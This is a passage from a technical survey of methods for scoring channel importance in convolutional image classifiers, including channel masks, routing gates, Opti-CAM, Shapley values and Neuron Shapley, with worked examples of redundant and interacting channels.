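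The chosen channels can reach the original logit even if they leave out some of the evidence for the class and all of the evidence against it. Suppose four channels contribute 5, 3, 2 and −4 to a logit, for a total of 6. The first two alone give 8, so they are sufficient, and the third gets a mask value of 0 although it adds 2 to the logit in the full network. The search can drop the third channel because it also drops the fourth, which counts against the class. The objective also ignores the other classes' logits. If the chosen channels give another class a higher logit, the network will change its label even though the set counts as sufficient.

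The same example shows why it is hard to prove that a set is the smallest possible. Adding the fourth channel to the first two lowers the logit from 8 to 4, which makes a sufficient set insufficient. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops search algorithms with provable guarantees for vision networks. Its guarantees of minimality rely on monotonicity, a condition that rules out such cases.

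For pixels, Fong and colleagues also describe a deletion version, which searches for the region whose removal lowers the score most, and a hybrid of preservation and deletion. Their channel experiments use only the preservation version, so the resulting masks show channels that are sufficient to preserve the score but may not be necessary.

### From one picture to a class

To get importances for a class, Fong and colleagues find the mask *m<sub>a\*</sub>* for every ImageNet validation photograph and average the masks of the class's *N* photographs:

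$$\bar m_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_{a^*}(x_i)$$

The masks are nearly binary, so a channel's average is roughly the share of photographs whose sufficient set includes it. With 50 photographs per class, a value of 0.8 means the channel was in the sufficient set for about 40 of them. Unlike a CHIP weight, this number does not depend on the scale of the channel's activations.

It has other drawbacks. A channel that only just qualifies for selection counts as much as one that supplies most of the logit. Complicated photographs have more influence on the average, because a photograph that needs 200 channels adds 200 ones to it, while one that needs 10 adds only 10. If the search picks each of the two interchangeable fur channels half the time, both get 0.5, although every photograph needs one of them.

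Fong and colleagues pick the channel with the highest average for each class and show two of these channels, both of which look specific to their class. They do not test whether closing a class's chosen channel lowers accuracy on that class. The averages also take a lot of computation. Running 300 steps for each of the 21 sizes on 50,000 photographs takes 315 million forward and backward passes through the later layers, compared with CHIP's hundred million forward runs.

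A class average also depends on which photographs went into it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this problem for circuits, small subnetworks that carry out one task, such as recognising crocodiles. Swapping a few example pictures for similar ones can change a circuit considerably. Their remedy works with any search method. They delete each picture with probability *p*, run the search on the rest, and repeat this many times. They then keep a component only if the search selected it in more than a share τ of the runs. With high confidence, the list of kept components then stays the same if somebody adds, removes or swaps up to *r* pictures:

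$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

If *p* and τ are both 0.9, *r* is 4. In the circuit for "African crocodile", this procedure kept a unit that responded to teeth and dropped one that responded to birds. On pictures unlike those used for the search, the stable circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and had up to 41% fewer neurons. One could apply the same voting to channel masks, but it would not remove a shortcut that most of the photographs share, and neither does CHIP's pooling.

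### One pattern against a whole class

In *Towards Global Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks with Concept Attribution*, Wu, Su and colleagues (2020) optimise over the whole class at once instead of averaging over pictures afterwards. Their method, Attacking for Interpretability, changes the pictures rather than the channels. It learns a single pattern that makes the network stop recognising a class when subtracted from that class's pictures. Channels whose activations fall when the pattern is subtracted count as important.

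Wu and colleagues chose this route because closing neurons separately ignores how they work together, while trying all combinations would cost too much. They find the pattern δ by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[S_c(x_i-\delta) + S_c\big(t(x_i-\delta)\big)\Big] + \lambda\lVert\delta\rVert_1$$

The first term lowers the class's logit on the altered photographs. In the second, *t* adds slight noise and rotates each photograph by up to five degrees, so the pattern has to work despite these small changes. Otherwise it might disable fragile filters that have little to do with the class. The L1 term keeps the pattern small so that it disturbs as few filters as possible.

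The method then scores the channels of each layer:

1. Run every photograph of the class with and without the pattern.
2. Average the fall in activation at each position of each channel.
3. Set negative values, where the activation rose, to zero.
4. Add up the values within each channel and rescale the sums to lie between 0 and 1.

Wu and colleagues learned a pattern for each of 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. To test the resulting channel scores, they multiplied each channel in a layer by its score, added the channels into one map, and trained a small "student" network to recognise the class from that map alone. For comparison, they trained other students on maps whose channel scores came from gradients averaged over the class. Half of the student's pictures showed the class, so guessing would give 50%. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

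| Network | Clean pictures | Pictures with the pattern | Student, gradient scores | Student, attack scores without *t* | Student, attack scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.71 | 9.73 | 88.99 | 89.18 | 95.92 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.15 | 9.07 | 83.83 | 88.96 | 98.26 |
| VGG-16 | 80.95 | 10.01 | 85.31 | 86.79 | 94.68 |

One small pattern was enough to stop the network from recognising a class in most photographs of that class. For ResNet-50, almost all of the advantage over gradient scores came from the noise and rotation, since without them the student did hardly better than the gradient student.

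The student test shows that the highest-scoring channels contain enough information to recognise the class, but not that the original network uses that information. If the pattern disrupts the texture of fur, every channel that responds to fur will become less active, including any that the later layers ignore for this class, and a student could still learn from those channels. The method never closes a channel, so it doesn't test whether the channels are sufficient or necessary.

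Like CHIP's weights, the scores depend on a channel's scale. But here a channel with larger activations gets a higher score, even if the next layer's weights cancel the difference. Step 3 also discards channels that count against the class, even though the pattern may lower the logit partly by increasing their activations.

Wu and colleagues did test sufficiency and necessity for pieces of pictures. They cut photographs into segments, grouped similar segments into concepts, and used the channel scores to rank the concepts. Adding the top five concepts to a blank picture restored more than 74% of the original accuracy. Removing them from the photographs reduced accuracy by more than 45% of its original value. So the scores help to find visual content that matters, which is reassuring but indirect evidence about the channels themselves.

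### Gates in every layer

The methods so far choose channels within a single layer. Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, put a gate on every channel of every convolutional layer and look for a path through the whole network. They call the method distillation guided routing. For one picture, it minimises

$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i(\Lambda) + \gamma\sum_k \lVert\lambda_k\rVert_1, \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0$$

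Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the untouched network assigns to class *i*, *q<sub>i</sub>*(Λ) is the probability from the gated network, and λ<sub>*k*</sub> holds the gates of layer *k*. The first term, the cross-entropy, is lowest when the two networks agree on all the probabilities. The second term pushes the gates towards zero. Neither term uses the true label, so the path found for a misclassified picture reproduces the mistake.

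All gates start at 1. The method runs 30 steps of gradient descent and checks after each one whether the gated network still gives the original top label. It keeps the best set of gates that does, or resets every gate to 1 if none does. Gates can also rise above 1, up to a limit of 10, to make up for the channels that have closed. A surviving channel may therefore be several times stronger than in the original network, so the path is sufficient only with this amplification.

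On the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, the paths through VGG16 kept 13.51% of the channels on average, or about 570 of 4,224. Accuracy for the top label stayed at 70.79% because the method only accepts paths that preserve the label. Top-five accuracy, which the method does not guarantee to preserve, fell only from 89.99% to 88.54%. Two simpler methods, which pruned the smallest weights or the least active channels until the label changed, had to keep about 89%.

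Wang, Su and colleagues also tested whether the path's channels are necessary by closing them in the otherwise intact network, starting with those that had the largest gates. Closing the top 1% of each path, which is five or six channels in the whole network, lowered accuracy by 33.84 percentage points. Closing the entire path of 570 channels lowered it to nearly zero. The first result is more impressive, because closing 570 channels, some of them in early layers that every class relies on, could lower accuracy for reasons less specific to the class. Closing equally many random channels would help to settle this, but they compare only with closing the path's weakest channels first.

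The gates also show how much photographs of one class can differ. When Wang, Su and colleagues grouped photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, by their gates, one group showed the fish from the side and another showed anglers holding it. A single average for "tench" would merge these two kinds of photograph. For 100 classes, online workers compared such groups with groups based on VGG16's last pooling layer. They found the gate-based groups more consistent in 52% of comparisons and the pooling-layer groups more consistent in 22%.

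Gates can also be part of the network from the start. *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2019) adds a small module to each layer that uses the incoming channels to select which filters to run. Training encourages the network to select few filters and to make the selection depend on the class. The network computes its output with only the selected filters, which saves time. But because training made the selections sparse and class-specific, they reveal little about how an ordinary CNN works.

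### Paths the network did not use

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* that even if a gated network preserves the original output with a small set of units, the original network may not have used those units.

Their argument depends on units that are "dead" for a picture, meaning that the ReLU has set their activation to zero. Closing a dead unit only replaces zero with zero, so the unit contributes nothing to the output. But closing an active unit changes the input to later layers, which can make a dead unit there active.

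For example, let units A and B have activations of 2 and 3, and let two units in the next layer compute

$$C = \mathrm{ReLU}(A-B), \qquad D = \mathrm{ReLU}(B), \qquad \text{output} = D + 1.5\,C$$

In the untouched network, C is 0, D is 3, and the output of 3 comes entirely from B through D. Closing A and C leaves this path, which is the correct explanation, and the output stays at 3. But closing B and D instead changes C to ReLU(2 − 0) = 2, and the output is again 1.5 × 2 = 3. Both paths have two units and give the right output, so the objective scores them equally, although the path from A through C contributed nothing to the original decision.

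To show that this can happen in a real network, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a pruning algorithm designed to go wrong. At each step, it removes the active units that contribute least and never removes a dead one. They ran it on VGG16 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs until 10% of the units remained. About 69% of those had originally been dead.

That result shows what the objective permits, which may differ from what a sensible search finds. For distillation guided routing, originally dead units made up only about 8% of the top 10% when the gates started at 1, the value Wang, Su and colleagues had chosen. The paths strayed much further when the gates started at random values. Gates set to 1 leave the network unchanged, and 30 steps don't take the search very far from there. So most of Wang, Su and colleagues' findings survive the objection, but some of their paths' credibility comes from the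 starting point rather than the objective.

Khakzar and colleagues propose choosing units by their contribution to the output, which they estimate as

$$c_j = \Big|\,a_j\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_j}\Big|$$

where *a<sub>j</sub>* is the unit's activation. Because this estimate uses a plain gradient, it suffers from saturation, and they offer a second version based on integrated gradients. Neither version can ever select a dead unit, because *a<sub>j</sub>* is then 0, so the absence of dead units from their paths is no evidence in itself. Better evidence comes from images they generated to excite the output through a chosen path alone. For a photograph of figs, the paths chosen by contribution produced recognisable figs. Paths from the pruning objective produced something like noise, except when the gates of distillation guided routing had started at 1.

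A silent channel may still matter. A network might recognise a horse partly because its channel for stripes is silent. Closing that channel changes nothing, but setting it to its average value could change the prediction from horse to zebra.

Gates in a single layer, as in CHIP and the masks of Fong and colleagues, are less prone to this problem. A gate multiplies its channel, so a channel that is zero stays zero whatever the gate's value. Closing other channels can still activate units in later layers that were inactive before, and the preserved logit may then come from those units. This cannot happen in a network built for CAM, where only a weighted sum follows the gated layer.

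### Sufficient for what?

Searching for a sufficient set of channels for a whole class raises another difficulty, which is easiest to see in a damaged network. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) studies networks made by repeatedly averaging the weights of ten copies, each trained on its own lopsided share of the data. One such CIFAR-10 network recognised none of the cats. The researchers learned channel gates for each class, with a penalty on open gates. With only the 41 channels of the "cat" circuit open, the network labelled 100% of the cats correctly.

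The paper takes this as a sign that the network still contains usable features of cats, which its final layer fails to use. New classifiers trained on the same features did much better, which supports this. But the circuit can't explain how the intact network recognises cats, because the network only gained that ability when channels were closed. The score for sufficiency also counts only pictures of cats, so a circuit that labelled every picture "cat" would get 100% too. The test for necessity is also uninformative here, because accuracy was already 0% before the circuit was removed. The two tests are more informative for ships. The intact network recognised 81.0% of them, the circuit alone 100%, and the network without the circuit none.

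False alarms are a serious problem for small circuits. Yu, Qin and Chen (2018), in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, kept only 10% of the filters in each of the last six convolutional layers of a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10. They chose the filters for each class by activation and gradient, without a search. The reduced networks recognised 98.6% of pictures from their own class but also accepted 11.0% of pictures from other classes. On a test set with 1,000 pictures of each of the ten classes, a reduced network would make 986 correct detections and 990 false ones. The network needed some of the removed filters to reject pictures from other classes.

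*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) extends the search to transformers. It compares photographs with copies in which only the object has been painted over, and looks for the connections that carry the difference. It uses 128 photographs per class and sets its thresholds so that the circuit keeps more than 80% of the original performance. This is still a search for a sufficient set, but specifically for connections that carry what the network needs from the object.

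### Opti-CAM

Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Opti-CAM*, use optimisation to make a heatmap. As in CAM, the heatmap is a weighted sum of a layer's channels, but the method finds the weights by gradient ascent, separately for each picture. With one adjustable number *u<sub>k</sub>* per channel, it computes

$$S(u) = \sum_k \mathrm{softmax}(u)_k\, A_k, \qquad u^* = \arg\max_u\; f_c\big(x\odot n(S(u))\big)$$

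The softmax makes the weights positive and sum to one. The function *n* enlarges the heatmap to the size of the picture *x* and rescales its values. Multiplying the picture by the rescaled heatmap hides the regions where the heatmap is low. The search is for the weights that give the masked picture the highest logit, *f<sub>c</sub>*.

This method adjusts only a few hundred numbers, fewer than a direct search for a pixel mask would, and its mask can take only shapes that the channels supply. It therefore needs no extra penalty for ragged masks. But like Score-CAM, it perturbs pixels and never turns off a channel, so its weights can't show which of two channels with identical activations the network used.

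Such masks are usually scored by average drop, the confidence drop used in the Cluster-CAM comparison. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) counts an image whose score rises as a drop of zero. On ResNet50, Opti-CAM's average drop was 1.5%, against 12.2% for Grad-CAM and 8.6% for Score-CAM. That is a large improvement, but Opti-CAM's search maximises nearly the same quantity that the test measures. On the same network, Opti-CAM did worse than Grad-CAM on insertion and deletion, which it does not optimise. Its insertion score was 62.0 against 66.3 (higher is better), and its deletion score was 19.7 against 14.7 (lower is better).

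For 92.8% of the photographs, ResNet50's confidence was higher on the masked picture than on the original. Nothing makes the search stop at the original score, so it may find what would raise the score most rather than what produced the original score. Fong and colleagues' rule at least uses the original logit as its threshold.

Zhang and colleagues also used hand-drawn boxes around the objects as masks. The average drop in confidence was 67.2% when VGG16 was given only the inside of the box and 44.0% when it was given only the outside. This suggests that an object alone is often not enough for VGG16 to keep its confidence, although blank areas are unusual in photographs and may themselves lower its confidence.

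The four main methods differ in what they change and in what they search for:

| Method | What it perturbs | What it optimises | Result belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel masks | Channels of one layer | Which channels to keep, for the highest logit at a fixed number | One image, or a class after averaging |
| Attacking for Interpretability | Pixels | One pattern that lowers the logit across a class | A class |
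| Distillation guided routing | Channels of all convolutional layers | Gates that preserve the probabilities with few open channels | One image |
| Opti-CAM | Pixels | Channel weights whose heatmap, used as a mask, gives the highest logit | One image |

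## What happens to the scores when channels overlap or interact?

A single importance score per channel fully describes a layer only if the channels' effects are additive, and often they aren't. When two channels carry the same evidence, either one may be enough for the network's prediction. Channels can also depend on each other: if a later layer responds only to a combination of two channels' patterns, neither channel has an effect without the other. The scoring rules described so far treat these cases differently, as an example with two channels shows.

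### Four networks that agree on every photograph

Suppose channels A and B are active together in every photograph of a class, each with a pooled activation of 1. The class score is 1 with both channels open and 0 with both closed. The table shows four networks that fit this description and the scores each rule gives to A and B.

| Network | Score with only A open | Score with only B open | Removing one at a time | Shapley values | CHIP-style regression |
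|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | (1+*r*)/(2+*r*) each |
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/(2+*r*) each |
| Effects add up | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Only A used | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

Removing one channel at a time, as Ablation-CAM does, gives two channels a score of 0 each when either one is enough to produce the class score. Someone who trusted those zeros might delete both channels and lose the class. When the network needs both channels, each gets a 1, so their scores add up to 2 even though the class score is only 1.

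For the regression, let *r* be the weight of a sample with one gate closed, relative to a sample with both gates open, and let *s* be the network's score with one channel open. The sample with both gates closed has no effect on the weights, because both pooled activations are zero there. Without a penalty, the regression minimises

$$(w_A+w_B-1)^2 + r\,(w_A-s)^2 + r\,(w_B-s)^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *w<sub>A</sub>* to zero gives (*w<sub>A</sub>* + *w<sub>B</sub>* − 1) + *r*(*w<sub>A</sub>* − *s*) = 0. The equation for *w<sub>B</sub>* has the same form, and subtracting one from the other shows that the two weights are equal. Both are therefore

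$$w = \frac{1+rs}{2+r}$$

When *r* = 1, each weight is 2/3 if either channel alone is enough (*s* = 1) and 1/3 if the network needs both (*s* = 0).

In CHIP, the two cases are harder to tell apart. Cui and colleagues first draw the number of open gates, with every number equally likely. The runs with one open gate are split between A and B, so each kind occurs half as often as a run with both open. The kernel favours runs close to the original network, which lowers *r* further. Because *r* is at most 1/2, the weights lie between 0.5 and 0.6 if either channel suffices and between 0.4 and 0.5 if the network needs both.

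Even this small difference exists only because CHIP's regression has no intercept. If it had one and gave all four gate settings equal weight, each channel would get 1/2 in both cases. Only the intercept would differ, at 1/4 if either channel suffices and −1/4 if the network needs both.

The scores also depend on the share of channels that a method closes. COAR, the later regression method, closes 5% of the filters at a time, so B is closed in only about one in twenty of the runs that test A. COAR would give each channel about 0.05 if either is enough and about 0.95 if the network needs both. These scores are close to those from removing one channel at a time.

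CHIP's L1 penalty can give different scores to channels that the network treats alike. Suppose either channel suffices, but A's pooled activation is 2 and B's is still 1. A needs only half of B's weight to make the same contribution, so the penalty favours A. Repeating the derivation shows that A's contribution exceeds B's by λ/(2*r*), unless B's reaches zero first. If λ and *r* are both 0.02, the contributions are about 0.75 and 0.25. A narrow kernel widens this gap by making *r* small.

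### What random gating adds

The four networks behave identically on unperturbed photographs. A regression of the class score on the two pooled activations could return any pair of weights that add up to 1, such as 1 and 0 or 0.3 and 0.7. More photographs would not help as long as A and B always varied together.

Random gates break this link, because whether a gate is open has nothing to do with the picture. If A is closed while B stays open, only the loss of A can account for the change in score. In the regression, the weights have a unique solution if the matrix of summed products of the activations has a non-zero determinant:

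$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} = 0, \qquad \det\begin{pmatrix}1+r & 1\\ 1 & 1+r\end{pmatrix} = r\,(2+r)$$

The left matrix comes from photographs alone and the right one from gated runs. If the network uses only A, the regression with gating correctly gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0. The determinant approaches zero as *r* does, so a very narrow kernel removes most of the benefit of gating. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) similarly reports that observational data alone cannot establish whether a whole model is unique among its peers.

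The gated runs put the network in a state it never reaches on real photographs, with A active and B inactive. They show how the network computes its score and what would happen if someone changed the network. The four networks classify ordinary pictures the same way, so the gated runs don't reveal any difference there.

### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953, in cooperative game theory, as a way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are channels and the payoff is the score. One opens the channels one at a time, in a random order, and records how much the score rises with each. A channel's Shapley value is the average rise it produces over all possible orders.

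Channel A has a Shapley value of 1/2 both when either channel suffices and when the network needs both. In the first case, A raises the score by 1 when it opens first and by 0 when it opens second. In the second case, these increases are swapped. In the earlier example, the score is 0.9 with both channels open, 0.8 with only the first and 0.2 with only the second, so the Shapley values are 0.75 and 0.15.

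For a layer with a set *N* of *n* channels, where *V*(*S*) is the score with only the channels in *S* open, the value of channel *k* is

$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{k\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[V(S\cup\{k\})-V(S)\big]$$

The binomial coefficient counts the sets of each size, so every size has the same total influence. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, lists the four axioms that single out this formula:

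- **Dummy player:** a channel that never changes the score, whichever others are open, gets zero.
- **Symmetry:** two channels that always have the same effect get the same value.
- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the score with all channels open minus the score with none open.
- **Linearity:** if a score is a weighted sum of two other scores, each channel's value is the same weighted sum of its values for those two.

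The proof that no other rule satisfies all four uses the fact that any score is a weighted sum of simple games. Each simple game has value 1 if every channel in a certain group is open and 0 otherwise. The channels in the group are interchangeable, so they must share this value equally, and the others get nothing. Linearity then determines each channel's share of the full score. For example, "either suffices" is the game for A plus the game for B minus the game for both together. A gets 1 from its own game and loses 1/2 in the joint one, so its share is 1/2.

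The axioms also explain why Shapley values are the same in two opposite cases. A and B play the same role in each network, and their values have to add up to 1, so any formula that satisfies symmetry and efficiency must give each of them 1/2. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* uses the "either suffices" game, with two identical models as the players, to prove that Shapley values cannot detect redundancy.

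A second number can distinguish the cases. It is the score with both channels open, minus the score with only A open, minus the score with only B open, plus the score with neither open. It equals −1 if either channel alone is sufficient, 1 if both are necessary, and 0 in the other two networks.

Sharing credit among copies can also make a ranking of channels misleading. Suppose ten interchangeable channels detect fur. Any one of them adds 1 to the score, and the others then add nothing. A single channel for collars adds 0.2. Each fur channel has a Shapley value of 0.1, so the collar channel ranks first, although fur adds five times as much to the score.

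FD-CAM avoids that problem by treating similar channels as a group. Li and colleagues measure how far the score falls when a channel's group is closed and how high it is when only that group is open, then average the two. If A and B form one group, each gets 1, whether the network needs both or either one is enough. The fur channels would then rank above the collar channel. But a channel's group is always the 5% of channels most similar to it, about 25 in VGG16's last convolutional layer. A channel with no real duplicates is therefore still grouped with others and can get credit for their effects.

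### Neuron Shapley

A layer of 512 channels has far too many orders to try them all. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, made the calculation practical for large networks. Their players are all the filters in a network, not only those in one layer, and the payoff is a measure of performance such as accuracy on a set of pictures. They remove a filter by fixing its output at its average over validation images. The algorithm works as follows:

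1. Draw a random order of all the filters.
2. Starting from the full network, remove the filters in that order and record how much performance falls at each step.
3. Once performance drops below a threshold, stop and count the remaining filters' contributions in this order as zero.
4. Update each filter's average contribution and a confidence interval around it.
5. Repeat, but measure only those filters whose interval still contains the 100th-largest average.

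The last step borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best slot machines without wasting coins on the others. Suppose the 100th-largest average is 0.004. A filter with an interval from 0.010 to 0.014 is clearly in the top 100, and one with an interval from −0.001 to 0.001 is clearly not, so neither needs more samples. A filter with an interval from 0.002 to 0.007 needs more because it could fall on either side of the cutoff. On SqueezeNet, a small CNN with 2,976 filters, this method needed 8.7% as many samples as random sampling, and the two methods' rankings had a correlation of 0.988.

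Stopping early cut the computation by about another factor of ten. Inception-v3 has 17,216 filters before its final layer, and removing a random 10% of them was enough to ruin accuracy, so most of each removal order needed no computation. Even so, scoring the filters for overall accuracy took 21 hours on 100 machines.

That fragility affects what the values mean. Suppose, for simplicity, that the network works normally until 10% of its filters are removed and then fails completely. A filter without a backup gets credit whenever it is among the first 10% removed. A filter with one perfect backup gets credit only if both are among the first 10% and the backup is removed first, which happens in about 0.5% of orders. It therefore gets a twentieth of the credit that a filter without a backup gets, rather than half. So Neuron Shapley still ranks backed-up filters low, though removing one filter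 at a time is more drastic and gives them zero.

When Ghorbani and Zou removed the ten highest-scoring filters from Inception-v3, its accuracy on held-out photographs fell from 74% to 38%. Removing 20 lowered it to 8%, and removing 30 left the model no better than guessing. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. Many of the top 100 filters were in early layers, which process every picture, so it is less surprising that a few of them could affect all classes.

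They also computed values for four single classes, after setting aside the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. For each class, removing 40 filters severely reduced the network's ability to recognise it but left overall accuracy intact. Removing filters by Shapley value harmed recognition of the class more than removing them by their individual effects, which suggests that interactions between filters matter in practice. For carousels, removing the top 20 filters reduced accuracy to 8%, compared with 40% when the filters were ranked by neuron conductance, a gradient-based method. These tests used only 25 photographs per class, so each photograph counts for four percentage points.

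Ghorbani and Zou then used the values to repair networks without retraining. A SqueezeNet trained to tell men's faces from women's correctly classified only 54.7% of Black women in a test set balanced by gender and race. They scored the filters by their contribution to accuracy on half of this set and removed those with the most negative values. On the other half, accuracy for Black women rose to 81.9%, and the average over all groups rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on the original kind of photograph fell slightly.

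In the other repair, they looked for filters that adversarial attacks exploit. Such attacks change a picture imperceptibly so that the network gives it a wrong label. Removing 16 filters cut an attack's success rate on Inception-v3 from almost 100% to 0.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 74% to 67%. They acknowledge that an attacker who knows which filters are gone can design a new attack, so this is not a real defence. However, the success rate of attacks designed on other networks fell by 37% on average.

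The filters' Shapley values for the attack and for ordinary accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.3. A filter's Shapley value therefore depends on the chosen measure of performance.

Later work uses the same idea for other purposes. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) also samples random orders to attribute a network's function to its units. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) ranks neurons to decide which to select when a network learns several tasks in turn under a tight capacity budget.

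### Shapley values in heatmaps

Several CAM methods use Shapley values for a single picture, but only some treat channels as the players. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* treats them this way, with the logit as the payoff. Its sampling method, SHAP-CAM, needs one run per channel for every random order, so 100 orders take 51,200 runs for one picture in the last layer of VGG16. The paper's faster method, LIFT-CAM, approximates the values in a single backward pass by comparing each activation with a reference value of zero, which avoids the saturation problem of plain gradients.

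The paper compared the channel weights of several methods with Shapley values estimated from 10,000 orders, using 500 ImageNet photographs. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for weights in the same proportions, was 0.980 for LIFT-CAM and 0.972 for Ablation-CAM, but only 0.489 for Grad-CAM and 0.195 for Score-CAM. So for VGG16's last layer and the logit, removing one channel at a time gives nearly the same answer as the full Shapley calculation with a fraction of the computation. Interactions there seem to be mild, but the channels with the largest values dominate the cosine similarity, so it could hide redundancy among the rest.

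If only a linear layer follows the channels, as in ResNet50, the channels don't interact in the logit. The drop in the logit from removing a channel then equals both its Shapley value and its LIFT-CAM score. Channels can still be redundant for the predicted label, even though their effects on the logit are additive. Suppose A and B each add 4 to the logit for "Pomeranian", and the strongest rival class has a logit of 3. Removing either channel leaves 4, so the label stays the same, but removing both leaves 0 and changes the label.

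*Shap-CAM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treats positions in the feature map as the players. It uses 10,000 samples per image because an exact calculation would need a run for every subset of positions. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, its average drop in confidence was 28.0%, compared with 31.5% for Score-CAM and 47.8% for Grad-CAM. Each position includes all the channels at that point, so the result cannot show which channel mattered.

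Cai's method, ShapleyCAM, also uses positions but replaces the sampling with a formula based on first and second derivatives. This takes much less computation, but the scores can be wrong when the output saturates. In a two-input version of the earlier saturation example, 1 − ReLU(1 − *x<sub>A</sub>* − *x<sub>B</sub>*), all derivatives are zero when both inputs are 1, so a formula based on them gives each input zero instead of its true Shapley value of 1/2.

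### Relevant to the task or hard to replace?

The two-channel example shows that a channel can carry all the evidence for a class and still be dispensable. In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) looked for the same split in real networks. They trained ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2, a compact CNN for mobile devices, on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, with five random seeds each. For every channel *i* in a layer of *n* channels, they calculated three quantities from 5,000 training pictures:

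$$\text{task information} = -\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho_{T,i}^2), \qquad \text{peer overlap} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho_{ij}^2)$$

$$\text{input capture} = \tfrac12\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{s_i}{\sigma_0^2}\Big)$$

Here ρ<sub>*T*,*i*</sub> is the correlation between channel *i*'s pooled activation and the network's margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. The correlation between channels *i* and *j* is ρ<sub>*ij*</sub>. The variance of channel *i*'s output is *s<sub>i</sub>*, and σ<sub>0</sub>² is the median of these variances across the layer. A correlation of 0.9 counts as 0.83 and a correlation of 0.1 as only 0.005. On this view, a channel is hard to replace if it has high input capture and low peer overlap.

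Before training, the rank correlation between input capture and task information within layers was 0.71 in ResNet-18 and 0.72 in VGG-16. After training, it averaged 0.012 over all three networks. The size of the drop depends somewhat on the network and the way of averaging, since a separate set of ResNet-18 networks tracked through training ended at 0.22. ConvNeXt-T, a more recent design, had a correlation of 0.154.

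The figure of 0.012 concerns how strongly a channel's output varies, which is only part of how replaceable the channel is. Peer overlap is a more direct measure of replaceability, and it was also nearly unrelated to relevance. Its correlation with a measure that almost coincides with task information was about 0.05.

Safaai and colleagues then removed 2,720 channels one at a time, without retraining, and recorded the rise in the network's loss. They also replaced each channel with a linear combination of eight others from the same layer. Among channels whose removal raised the loss by more than 0.001, the substitute did better than plain removal in 84.3% of cases and undid a median of 68.7% of the damage. The share of damage undone had a correlation of 0.423 with the accuracy of the substitute and 0.225 with task information. Among channels with similar task information, the correlation with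 accuracy was still 0.218, so accuracy helps to predict the repair even after task information is taken into account. This is unsurprising, since a more accurate copy should repair more damage.

The damage from plain removal was much harder to predict. Input capture and peer overlap together explained less than 4% of its variation. Among pairs of channels with the same input capture, removing the one with more peer overlap did less damage in 55.3% of cases, only slightly better than chance.

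The two-channel example suggests a reason. A and B are identical on every photograph in all four networks, yet in the network that needs both, removing A destroys the score. Replacing A with a copy of B restores it completely, because later layers then receive the signal through A's connections. Peer overlap measures whether the information exists elsewhere in the layer, but later layers may lack the connections to use it from there.

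Retraining can create such connections. When Safaai and colleagues removed many channels at once and briefly retrained the networks, scores based on input capture and peer overlap preserved accuracy better than scores based on task information. The best of the former beat the best of the latter by 8.0 percentage points on ResNet-18, 6.6 on VGG-16 and 10.1 on MobileNetV2, averaged over different amounts of pruning. On VGG-16, however, simply removing the filters with the smallest weights was better still, by 9.7 points. (The comparison also includes a pruning method called CHIP, which is unrelated to Cui and colleagues' method.)

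An importance number therefore measures at most one of several properties of a channel. Task information measures how much the channel's activity reveals about the margin, and it cannot distinguish A from B even if the network does not use B. Removing A shows whether the current network depends on A. A Shapley value gives A's share of the credit, and peer overlap indicates whether other channels carry the same signal. A CHIP weight mixes the effects of removing a channel from many subnetworks, so a weight of about 0.5 is compatible with three of the four networks in the table.

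Closing channels in pairs would separate those three, but VGG16's last convolutional layer has 130,816 pairs. Closing two channels at a time may also not be enough. In the early layers of Safaai and colleagues' networks, 28% to 48% of channels had a single near-duplicate. But in the deepest layers, where CHIP and most CAM methods work, 67% to 78% of channels needed at least ten others to reproduce their signal about as well as the whole layer could.

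## Does an important channel stand for something a person can name?

In CHIP's comparison of three classes, the bullfrog shared more highly weighted channels with the tree frog than with the zebra. We need to know what the shared channels detect to learn anything about frogs from this. They might respond to wet skin, a crouching outline or the pond weed around both animals, and we would expect the classifier to make different mistakes in each case.

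### Pictures that excite a channel

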